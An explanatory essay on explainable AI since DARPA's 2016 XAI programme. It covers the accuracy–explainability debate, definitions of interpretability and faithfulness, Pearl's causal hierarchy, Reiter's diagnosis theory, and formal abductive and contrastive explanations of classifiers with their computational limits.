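# Causal Explanation and Explainable AI since DARPA's XAI Programme

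## What did DARPA ask for, and what do the terms mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into how to help people understand why an AI system produced a particular output. The label spread after 2016, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for machine-learning systems that come with explanations. Researchers had worked on explanations for AI programs since the 1970s, though those programs worked very differently. A causal explanation is an account of what brought about an outcome. An AI system's output can have two kinds of causal explanation. An applicant who asks why a lender turned her down may want to know what in the lender's software led to the refusal, or what in her own finances did, and the two answers may differ.

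### The 2016 call

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA-BAA-16-53, 10 August 2016), traced the problem partly to AI's own success. Early AI programs drew logical inferences over symbols that a person could more or less read, and engineers could use a trace of the steps to construct an explanation. But these programs cost too much to build and coped badly with the complexity of the real world. The methods that replaced them learn from data. The most prominent is the deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody decides what an individual unit should stand for, and the numbers in the middle layers need not match any concept that people have a word for, so an engineer can print out all these numbers and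 still not know why the network labelled one photograph a truck and another a bus.

DARPA wanted the explanations to serve end users, who depend on a system's decisions or recommendations and have to judge when to act on them. Its examples included an intelligence analyst who must choose which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate further, and a test operator who must work out how to use a new autonomous system on future missions. A network's connection strengths would be of little use to either of them. DARPA therefore asked each team to build an explanation interface together with its explainable model, and it reserved a separate strand of work for the psychology of explanation. The programme's manager, David Gunning, told bidders the next day to expect eight to twelve teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each (slides in Gunning 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence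 (XAI)*). Eleven development teams and one psychology team started work in May 2017, and the programme ran until 2021.

DARPA assumed that there was "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. In its view, deep learning is often the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests, are easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning's slides plotted about a dozen techniques on a chart of accuracy against explainability. The chart is labelled "notional", and nobody had measured the positions. Three years later, in the 2019 overview *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote slightly more cautiously that there "seems to be" an inherent tension.

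Researchers still dispute whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. According to *Improving Explanations* (2026), one side holds that simpler models lose accuracy because they are simple. The other accepts this in theory but argues that the loss seldom appears in practice, and that nobody has an objective measure of interpretability with which to plot the trade-off. Few experiments have tested the question. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one by Johansson and colleagues, who compared opaque ensembles (many models whose predictions are pooled) with decision trees and decision lists on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The ensembles performed better, but by a limited margin. Another study in the same survey, on real-world policy problems, found no direct trade-off and found that supposedly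 interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Both settings differ greatly from the video and multimedia data that DARPA wanted analysts to search, so the studies are weak evidence that an interpretable model could replace a deep network there.

DARPA suggested three strategies for loosening the trade-off, as examples rather than a complete list. "Deep explanation" meant altering deep learning so that a network learns features people can name, or training a second network to generate explanations, much as captioning networks describe pictures. "Interpretable models" meant using other learning techniques that yield "more structured, interpretable, or causal models", such as short lists of if-then rules with probabilities attached. "Model induction" meant treating the original model as a black box, feeding it inputs, observing the outputs, and inferring a simpler model that approximates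 its behaviour. DARPA's example was a system by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that fits a small linear model to a large model's behaviour near a single case.

DARPA's call thus lists causal models under interpretable models, citing work by Maier and colleagues (2010) on learning causal relationships in a domain from data about that domain. Such a model would make the predictions itself, and people could follow it because its parts would represent causes and effects they recognise. Another approach is to keep an opaque network, experiment on it, and build a causal model of what happens inside it. The programme's own causal project, led by the company Charles River Analytics, took this second approach, so its causal claims were about the network rather than the domain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning's 2017 programme update, therefore classifies the project as model induction.

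What the user was supposed to get out of all this Gunning put as six questions, addressed to the AI system. The user should be able to ask it:

- why it did what it did
- why it did not do something else
- in which cases it succeeds
- in which cases it fails
- when it deserves the user's trust
- how the user can put a mistake right

He repeated them in the 2017 update and again with Aha in 2019. The slides pair each question with the reply a satisfied user would give, such as "I understand why" or "I understand why not". The last question, "How do I correct an error?", is paired with "I know why you erred", which diagnoses the error but doesn't explain how to correct it. DARPA seems to have known that it was asking a lot by including help with correcting mistakes. The call qualifies this help with "perhaps", the slides mark it as extra credit, and DARPA conceded that it would be beyond most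 machine-learning techniques of the day.

The questions also differ in how much they have to do with explanation. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern a single output. Those on success, failure and trust concern behaviour over many cases, and a good record of test results might answer them without any account of how the model works. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. Accuracy is not enough for trust when the conditions of use differ from those of training, or when the people affected care about things an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as racial bias in a system that forecasts crime.

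### Interpretability, transparency and explainability

According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems more understandable to people through effective explanations, and because the teams were interested in the psychology of explaining. Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Explainability in this sense depends partly on the audience, so they concluded that no automatic score could establish whether an explanation works and that researchers would have to run experiments with people.

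Lipton's account of the vocabulary starts from the model instead. He found that machine-learning papers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and that when authors did give reasons, those reasons conflicted. He sorted the proposals into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanations are a looser category that covers what else we can learn from the model, for example through plain-language captions, pictures of what a network responds to, and similar past cases.

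Transparency comes at three levels. A model is simulatable, in Lipton's term, if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but generally cannot prove this for a deep network. A lender might add an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands, and approve the loan when the total reaches 100. This formula is simulatable because anyone can work it out on paper, and decomposable because each term has a plain meaning.

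Lipton observed that a deep decision tree or a long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and that a linear model often matches a deep one only when given heavily processed features that are hard to interpret. A chart like Gunning's, which puts decision trees at one end of a single explainability axis, therefore doesn't show how explainability depends on a model's size and features. Lipton's levels have lasted better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses them to classify models, and its decision trees count as simulatable only because the researchers capped their depth.

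A decomposable model can still mislead readers about causes. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk from several features, including vaccination. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency, because people at high risk get vaccinated more often. Readers can see the weight in either case and may easily draw a conclusion about whether vaccines prevent flu, but the weight does not support one.

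Working definitions can draw on both accounts. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. A model is transparent if its workings are open to inspection and simple enough to follow. Transparent models are highly interpretable, but tools for inspecting an opaque model may make it more interpretable too. Explainability, as DARPA meant it, is the ability of a whole system, including its interface, to give users explanations that help them. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards.

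An explanation produced separately from the model's computation may misdescribe it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. In its 2016 call, DARPA suggested that researchers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Lipton worried about this kind of explanation. He cites a system by Krening and colleagues in which one program learns to play a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, learns to describe the first program's strategy. The second program is rewarded for sounding like a human player, so its sentences may be plausible and still misdescribe how the first program chose its moves. Lipton compared this to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often masked racial or gender discrimination.

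Some critics think post-hoc explanation cannot avoid the problem. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in the glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe an explanation as usually a second, simpler model that stands in for the first. They argue that if the second model were completely faithful, the first would no longer be a black box and nobody would need XAI, so the second is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is stronger against a stand-in for an entire model than against a statement about one case. Suppose our lender refuses an applicant who has an income of 50, savings of 20 and a score of 90. The statement "With savings of 25 and the same income, the lender would have approved" is a partial explanation because it does not reproduce the lender's formula, but it is exactly true of that formula.

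Inherently interpretable models were one of three strategies in DARPA's call. Afroogh and colleagues also hold that the programme made post-hoc methods mainstream and left interpretable models as something of an afterthought, which may well be true of the field that developed afterwards, though not of the call itself.

Usage has not settled in the ten years since. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 15 interviews with practitioners and academics. In 10 of them, interviewees took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of the particular output. They treated explainability as the broader and less technical term. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) instead uses interpretability for how the model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence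 (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property of the whole system and its governance. It credits this partly to Lipton, though his own three levels all concern the model and its training. In October 2026, Zhong's *GFGE* found that some researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability and others use them interchangeably, often because of intuitions specific to their discipline. Lipton's advice to define interpretability before claiming that a method achieves it still seems right, since the claim means little without a definition.

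### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

None of these definitions settles what a good answer to "why?" should contain. For causal answers, much of the field relies on a framework by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its basic object is the structural causal model: a set of variables, with equations that say how each is determined by the others and by outside factors. For the applicant's finances one equation will do. Let I be income and S savings, and suppose that in the world

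S = 0.3I + U.

Here U stands for everything other than income that affects savings, such as rent, habits or an inheritance. Each extra thousand of income adds three hundred to savings. The equals sign works as it does in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left. Adding to someone's savings does not raise her pay, even though algebra lets us rearrange the equation to compute income from savings. Ordinary equations cannot show which variable causes the other, and Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, complains that until a few decades ago scientists had no mathematical way to write that mud does not cause rain.

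Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels. The lowest is association, which he also calls seeing. Its questions have the form P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. What savings do applicants with an income of 60 tend to have? Given savings of 40, what income should we expect? The lender can answer both from its files without any view about what causes what.

The middle level is intervention, or doing. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable to a value from outside, overriding its usual equation. For example, a relative might give the applicant enough cash to bring her savings to 40. To work out do(S = 40), we replace S = 0.3I + U with S = 40 and leave everything else unchanged, so her income stays at 50. If we had only observed savings of 40 in a stranger's file, we would have raised our estimate of the stranger's income, since high savings usually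 go with high pay.

With do(I = 60) seeing and doing may agree, but only if income and U vary independently. Suppose instead that family wealth raises both. Applicants who earn 60 then come from richer families, on average, than applicants who earn 50, and the gap in savings between the two groups will exceed the 3 that a rise in income brings by itself. If Z is the only such common cause, Pearl's remedy is to compare people at the same level of Z and then average over how common each level is:

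P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

Records can supply everything on the right-hand side, but not the assumption that Z is the only common cause. Pearl points out that in this three-variable case the data could neither support nor refute that assumption, so the answer depends entirely on the analyst's diagram. Sometimes several answers are consistent with both the diagram and the data, even when there is plenty of data. The question is then not identifiable, which means that the available evidence is not enough to single out one answer.

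Counterfactuals are at the top. They concern what would have happened in this same case if some variable had been different. Pearl gives the example of Joe, who spent two years at college and earns a certain salary, and asks what he would have earned had he finished. *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) sets out the standard calculation in three steps, which apply directly to our applicant.

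1. Abduction: use what happened to work out the outside factors. Her income is 50 and her savings are 20, so 20 = 0.3 × 50 + U, and U = 5.
2. Action: replace the mechanism of the variable in question. Set I = 60.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the outside factors from the first step. S = 0.3 × 60 + 5 = 23.

Had her income been 60, her savings would have been 23. An intervention that sets every applicant's income to 60 would produce average savings of 18, if U averages zero across applicants. Her figure is 5 higher because it retains whatever raises her savings above the norm.

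It also depends on the equation being right. If each extra thousand of income really added five hundred to savings, the same facts about her would give U = −5 and counterfactual savings of 25. Her file fits both equations equally well. This illustrates why Pearl calls the three levels a hierarchy, in which information from a lower level generally cannot answer a question from a higher one. Observation alone does not reveal the effects of actions, however large the dataset. A controlled experiment does not show how a particular patient who took the drug would have fared without it, because we cannot observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same time.

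Pearl placed nearly all machine learning, including deep networks, at the level of association, arguing that a system cannot get beyond that level just by fitting observed data, however cleverly. Later writers mostly agree about ordinary models. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, says that standard concept bottleneck models can answer only observational questions. But *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places multi-armed bandits, programs that try out actions and learn from the results, at the level of intervention, and Lipton had already remarked that reinforcement learners can pick up causal relations between their own actions and what follows.

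Pearl's table lists "Why?" under counterfactuals, next to "Was it X that caused Y?" On that reading, answering the first of Gunning's questions, "Why did you do that?", takes more information than any record of inputs and outputs contains, though such a record may be enough to answer "When do you fail?"

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The lender's software is also a causal system, with one equation: score = I + 2S. The question "would a higher income have changed the decision?" therefore has an answer in both systems, the software and the applicant's finances.

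If we change the income field in the software from 50 to 60 and leave the savings field at 20, the score rises from 90 to 100 and the lender approves. But an actual applicant who had earned 60 would also have saved 23, so her score would have been 60 + 46 = 106. Each extra thousand of income adds one point if savings stay fixed and 1.6 points if savings respond. Both results are correct. The first describes how the formula responds to a change in one input, and the second describes what would have happened to a person whose savings depend on her income.

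They also need very different evidence. Anyone with access to the software can rerun it with any inputs, and since the formula has no hidden U, two runs settle a counterfactual about it exactly. Nobody can rerun the applicant's finances, so the 106 depends on whether an equation about how people save is correct. Unsurprisingly, work on XAI has mostly focused on explaining the model. The glossary by Afroogh and colleagues notes that "explanation" in this literature generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

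A cause in the model changes the model's output, while a cause in the world changes the real outcome or the person's real circumstances. Savings are a cause in the lender's model. If the applicant borrows 5 from her brother on the day the lender checks her account, her savings read 25, her score reaches 100, and she gets the loan. The borrowed money does not make her any better able to repay it. Lipton describes the same manoeuvre with real credit ratings. The credit-scoring company FICO used logistic regression, a simple linear method, and gave interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of its inputs, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, without changing their underlying ability to pay.

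Something can also be a cause in the world without being part of the model. If a lender's software scores savings and ignores income, a pay rise could still get an applicant her loan by increasing her savings.

Pearl counted explainable AI among the research efforts that suffer from the lack of causal models. He grouped it with other attempts to make learning systems robust when conditions change, and argued that robustness requires a causal model of the environment. This seems right for questions about the world. But explaining what the lender's formula does with a given pair of numbers requires only the formula, and the explanation can be perfectly faithful even if the model represents the world very inaccurately.

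Lipton recounts a medical case of this, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. "Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" would be a faithful explanation of the output and name a real cause in the model, but the treatment was what lowered the actual risk. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed care most urgently would give asthma patients less of the treatment that had been keeping them alive, and the predictions would stop being true.

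## How did fault diagnosis become a way to explain classifiers?

Many of the early AI programs that could explain their conclusions were diagnostic. They worked out which disease a patient had, or which part of a machine had failed, and the doctor or engineer who had to act on the answer wanted reasons. The best known is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and which antibiotics to use.

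### What MYCIN's explanations left out

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. For example, if an organism was rod-shaped, did not hold Gram's stain and grew without oxygen, that was evidence that it belonged to the genus *Bacteroides*. The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about identity, then checked whether their conditions held by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

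At that point the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again displayed the rule one step further up the chain. The command HOW displayed the rules that had produced a given conclusion. These explanations were faithful almost by construction, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it computed with.

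William Clancey, who used MYCIN's rules in a program for teaching medical students, found that the rules did not explain enough. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and discolours the teeth. MYCIN gave the right advice without this information, so the people who wrote the rule had left it out, and WHY could only repeat the rule. A student who doesn't know the reason cannot judge whether a dangerous infection would justify an exception.

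Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were not medical reasons. One rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was over 17, so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguished this condition from the others, so a student reading it might think 17 was a medically significant age. WHY and HOW gave the causes of MYCIN's behaviour, or causes in the model, but the students also needed causes in the world.

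Some programs of the period represented cause and effect. Sholom Weiss, Casimir Kulikowski and colleagues at Rutgers University built CASNET to diagnose glaucoma. It stored a network of disease states with arrows from causes to effects, for example from raised pressure in the eye to optic nerve damage, and from that damage to loss of vision. Test results counted for or against particular states, and the program looked for a causal path that fitted them. Its explanations could therefore follow the course of the disease. But specialists had to draw the network by hand, and a program for another disease would have needed another network.

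### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a method that needed no rules linking symptoms to faults. It starts from a description of how a system behaves when every part works. If the system behaves differently, at least one part must be faulty, and logic can narrow down which.

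Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, restates the theory with three ingredients. The system description SD is a set of logical statements about how the parts are connected and what each does when it works. COMP is the set of components, and Ab(c) means that component c is behaving abnormally. OBS is what somebody observed. There is something to diagnose when

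SD ∪ {¬Ab(c) : c ∈ COMP} ∪ OBS

is inconsistent, meaning that the description, the observations and the assumption that every component works cannot all be true together.

Suppose a circuit has three inverters, devices that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Inverter A feeds both B and C. The input to A is 0, so A should output 1, and B and C should each output 0. Instead, B and C both output 1.

A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. If A and B both worked, B's output would be 0, so {A, B} is a conflict set. By the same reasoning, {A, C} is too. {B, C} is not, since B and C could both be working but receiving a wrong signal from A.

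A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction, and it must be minimal, meaning that no member can be left out. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, where a hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict. Here {A} is a diagnosis because A belongs to both conflicts. So is {B, C}, which takes B from one conflict and C from the other. {A, B} also hits both conflicts, but it is not a diagnosis because A alone is enough. Under the first diagnosis, A wrongly output 0 and the other two inverted it correctly, while under the second, A output 1 and both B and C failed to invert it.

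The theory gives no basis for choosing between the two diagnoses. If each inverter fails independently one time in a hundred, then A failing alone is 99 times as likely as B and C failing together, but the logic does not include failure rates. Measuring the wire leaving A would settle the matter, since a reading of 0 would mean that A is faulty and a reading of 1 would mean that B and C are.

### From faulty parts to decisive features

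A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as applicants to approve and applicants to refuse. It can classify someone without any component being broken, so there is no obvious fault to diagnose. To apply fault diagnosis anyway, we create a contradiction. We take the applicant's actual feature values, add the false statement that the classifier gave a different answer, and ask which feature values make that answer impossible. The features take the place of components, and "abnormal" means only that a feature may take a value other than its actual one. Marques-Silva, who sets out this translation, concedes that it may look "somewhat artificial", but it allows Reiter's mathematics to be applied to classifiers.

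Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a job and also have either savings or a guarantor. With x1 for the job, x2 for the savings and x3 for the guarantor, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

x1 AND (x2 OR x3).

An applicant with all three, written (1,1,1), gets the loan. Why? Her job and her savings are enough to guarantee it, whether or not she has a guarantor. So are her job and her guarantor. These sets, {1,2} and {1,3}, are the abductive explanations of the approval. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. (Pearl's "abduction" step, which works out the outside factors in a case, is a different use of the word.)

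A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that, if changed, could change the output. She would be refused without a job, so {1} is one. She would also be refused if she lost both her savings and her guarantor, but not if she lost only one of them, so {2,3} is the other.

In symbols, let κ be the classifier, v the actual input and c = κ(v) its output. A set of features X is sufficient for the output if

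for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set Y is enough to allow a change if

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Abductive and contrastive explanations are the sets of features that meet these conditions but would fail them if we removed any feature. An explanation is therefore "smallest" if it has no unnecessary features, even if another explanation is shorter, so {1} and {2,3} both count.

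The answers have the same form as those for the circuit. The conflicts {A, B} and {A, C} correspond to the abductive explanations {1,2} and {1,3}, and the diagnoses {A} and {B, C} to the contrastive explanations {1} and {2,3}. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that, in general, the abductive explanations of an output are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Once they had translated the problem, their proof took only one line, because the result follows from Reiter's theorem.

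The duality can also be shown directly. Suppose we fix some features and leave the rest free. If the free features include a whole contrastive explanation, such as {2,3}, the output can change, so the fixed features do not guarantee it. A sufficient set must therefore contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Conversely, if the fixed features include at least one from each, no combination of free features can change the output.

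People had usually treated "why?" and "why not?" as separate questions, and DARPA's list for users includes both. The duality means that a complete set of answers to one determines the answers to the other. Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to produce the first algorithm for listing all the abductive explanations of an output. A single answer to "why?" does not determine the answers to "why not?", so someone told only "because you have a job and savings" cannot work out that losing the savings would be harmless.

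These explanations are also useful for models that people regard as transparent. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree for noughts and crosses in which the path to one output tests five features, although two of the five conditions are enough to guarantee that output. He cites results showing that the number of superfluous conditions can grow without limit as features are added. A person can therefore follow every step of such a tree and still misjudge which features mattered.

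A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some new values of the named features would change the output if all the other features stayed the same. Suppose an applicant with a job but no savings and no guarantor is refused a loan. The set {2}, which names savings, is a contrastive explanation, because savings would get her the loan, but only if she keeps her job. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a kind of explanation that also covers the other features. For this applicant, the explanation would be that she should acquire savings and keep her job, and that a guarantor makes no difference.

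Abductive and contrastive explanations are both about causes in the model. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, applied them to sequences of events that satisfy or violate a specification, and found that contrastive explanations coincide there with a published notion of cause derived from Joseph Halpern's work on actual causes. But the definitions let every feature vary independently, including in combinations that never occur. If everyone with a job has savings, for example, having a job guarantees approval among real applicants, so {1} should be an abductive explanation by itself. Some researchers therefore add constraints that rule out impossible inputs, but this requires knowing which inputs are impossible.

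Clancey's complaint applies to these explanations too. If a classifier contained MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the abductive explanation for its advice against the drug would be that the patient is under eight. That explanation would be correct, minimal and provably sufficient, but it would omit the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline can stain children's developing teeth.

### How a solver finds an explanation

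The simplest method starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, describe it as fairly standard. At each step, a solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied, checks whether the output can change if only the remaining features are fixed. For the applicant at (1,1,1), the method runs as follows.

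1. Drop the job, and fix savings and guarantor. The output can change, because someone without a job is refused. Put the job back.
2. Drop the savings, and fix job and guarantor. The output cannot change. Leave the savings out.
3. Drop the guarantor as well, and fix only the job. The output can change, because an applicant might have neither savings nor a guarantor. Put the guarantor back.

The result is {1,3}. If we had tried the guarantor before the savings, we would have got {1,2}. One pass is enough because a feature we could not drop earlier still can't be dropped once fewer features are fixed. The same method finds contrastive explanations if we start with every feature free and go through them in turn, fixing each one only if the output can still change afterwards.

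The example also shows why the tests cannot run in parallel. Separate tests would find that savings and the guarantor can each be dropped, but dropping both destroys the guarantee. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) identifies this sequential testing as a bottleneck for images, where each pixel is a feature and there may be hundreds or thousands of tests. The order of the tests also affects the length of the explanation and the running time. Choosing a good order requires some idea of which features are important, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

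Even a single test can take a lot of computation. Three yes-or-no features give only eight inputs to check, but 60 give more than a quintillion. Solvers avoid checking them all by learning from the contradictions they find. For a neural network, the solver receives the network's arithmetic as constraints. The most common kind of unit, called a ReLU, outputs its weighted sum of inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the solver has to consider both possibilities for every unit, which means about a million combinations for 20 units and a 91-digit number of them for 300.

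Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size, gives similar results. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) summarises results from 2020 on finding the shortest explanation. For decision trees, finding a shortest abductive explanation is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids an explosion in running time in the worst case. For neural networks it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which is thought to be harder still, because the search is over sets of features and each set must be checked against all inputs. Shortest contrastive explanations are one step easier to find in both cases, with efficient methods for trees and an NP-hard problem for networks. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), even finding an abductive explanation of a ReLU network whose length is within a factor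 of roughly √n of the shortest, where n is the number of features, remains Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

The dropping method above avoids part of this difficulty because it looks for an explanation with nothing superfluous in it, not the shortest one. This makes the problem tractable for decision trees. Marques-Silva also objects to treating hard problems as unsolvable in practice. Modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and he reports that for random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, exact explanations have been quicker to compute than heuristic ones. Exact explanations have been much harder to compute for neural networks.

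### The size of network that can be explained

Huang and Marques-Silva reported in 2023 that exact explanations were feasible for networks of about 20 ReLU units. They reached 300 units by using a weaker guarantee, under which an abductive explanation has to hold only for inputs within a chosen distance of the actual one. Each test then becomes a search for an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that changes the output, and researchers had already spent years building tools for that search. The networks Huang and Marques-Silva used came from an aircraft collision-avoidance system and had only five input features, so each explanation took five tests.

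The chosen distance affects what counts as an explanation. The earlier lender adds income to twice savings and approves scores of at least 100. An applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 23 scores 106. If neither figure may move by more than 2, she is approved in any case, and the explanation is the empty set. If they may move by up to 4, fixing her savings is enough to guarantee approval, but fixing her income is not. If they may move by up to 10, only fixing both guarantees it. All three explanations correctly answer "why was she approved?", each for a different range of alternatives, and a user who doesn't know the range could easily misread them.

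Most of the recent work on images uses very small distances. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) speed up the tests by merging units that behave alike. This produces a smaller network whose range of possible outputs always includes the original's output, so any set of pixels sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a test fails, they split some of the merged units and retry. This method cut computing time by 36 to 56 per cent on three collections of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

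Boumazouza and colleagues instead give up proving that an explanation is minimal. They compute bounds on how much each pixel could contribute to changing the output, and discard batches of pixels whose combined contribution is too small to change it. The remaining pixels are guaranteed to be sufficient, but some may be unnecessary. They used this method to explain a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory on the same network.

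| Work | Network | Allowed change in each feature | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026 | 7 to 60 inputs, hidden layers of 16 and 8 units | any value | 0.3 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | MNIST, hidden layers of 200 units | 0.01 | 2 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 20 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | GTSRB, convolutional | 0.01 | 2.8 hours |
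| Boumazouza and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, small residual network | 0.008 | 32 minutes, not proved minimal |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so they show orders of magnitude, not a ranking. The 0.3 seconds covers both a contrastive explanation and an abductive one for the changed input. The size of the allowed change matters at least as much as the size of the network. Bassan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has more than four million connection weights, many times as many as the residual network, but their guarantee covers changes only about an eighth as large. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which nobody would notice. Such an explanation shows which pixels protect the output against faint noise, but not that the network would still recognise a traffic sign if we painted over the rest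 of the picture.

Other work from 2026 also shows uneven progress. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares several methods on networks with 200 units per hidden layer, and only some of them finished for every size of network. The established tool VeriX failed on most of the image tasks but did well on medical data. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), which studies networks whose units send on-off pulses over time, reports that explanations took hours with one type of solver; its researchers also tried another. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) extends its tests to five more complex designs, including a very small residual network, but still uses handwritten digits. All this is far from the models most people now use, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*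 (2026) acknowledges that the underlying checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks. Its solution is to use a neural additive model, which adds up the outputs of many small networks, one per feature, so the solver can examine each network separately and needs far fewer tests.

Bassan and colleagues compared their guaranteed explanations with those of two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which estimate from samples whether a set of pixels is sufficient. On handwritten digits, only 25 per cent of the Anchors explanations and 22 per cent of the SIS explanations were sufficient within the allowed distance. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 3 per cent and zero. However, Anchors aims for high probability rather than certainty, and it took about a second, compared with 20 minutes for the exact method. The longer wait is easier to justify for a classifier used in an aircraft than for one used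 in a photo album.

The length of explanations is a more awkward problem for DARPA's end users. In 2026 tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, abductive explanations for neural networks contained about 20 features on average, while the sets of features to change contained about two. Explanations for images are much longer. When Bassan and colleagues raised the allowed change on handwritten digits from 0.007 to 0.012, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 of the 784 pixels. For the residual network, Boumazouza and colleagues could discard an average of 241 or 476 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on the configuration, so more than half of the picture remained in the explanation. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* produces logical formulas instead of lists of pixels, and a single explanation can take up hundreds of megabytes.

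One response is to explain in units larger than pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses concepts that people have words for, and identifies which of them are enough to secure an output or to change it. These explanations should be much easier to read, but they also depend on how well the method finds and erases a concept in the network, which is harder to verify than the value of a pixel.

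### Did the XAI programme revive diagnosis?

Researchers began explaining machine-learning models with diagnosis techniques that were already in use elsewhere. Reiter's conflicts and diagnoses had become everyday tools in automated reasoning, where engineers use them to find out which of a large set of constraints cannot hold together. Huang and Marques-Silva note that their method, which drops features in turn, mimics a well-known 1991 method for linear programming, and that the idea goes back to earlier work in other fields. The faster variant they use for large numbers of features dates from 2004, and the standard way of listing all explanations from 2016. DARPA did not revive these techniques. Its 2016 call cited work from the MYCIN era as a precedent, but none of the three strategies it suggested was logical diagnosis.

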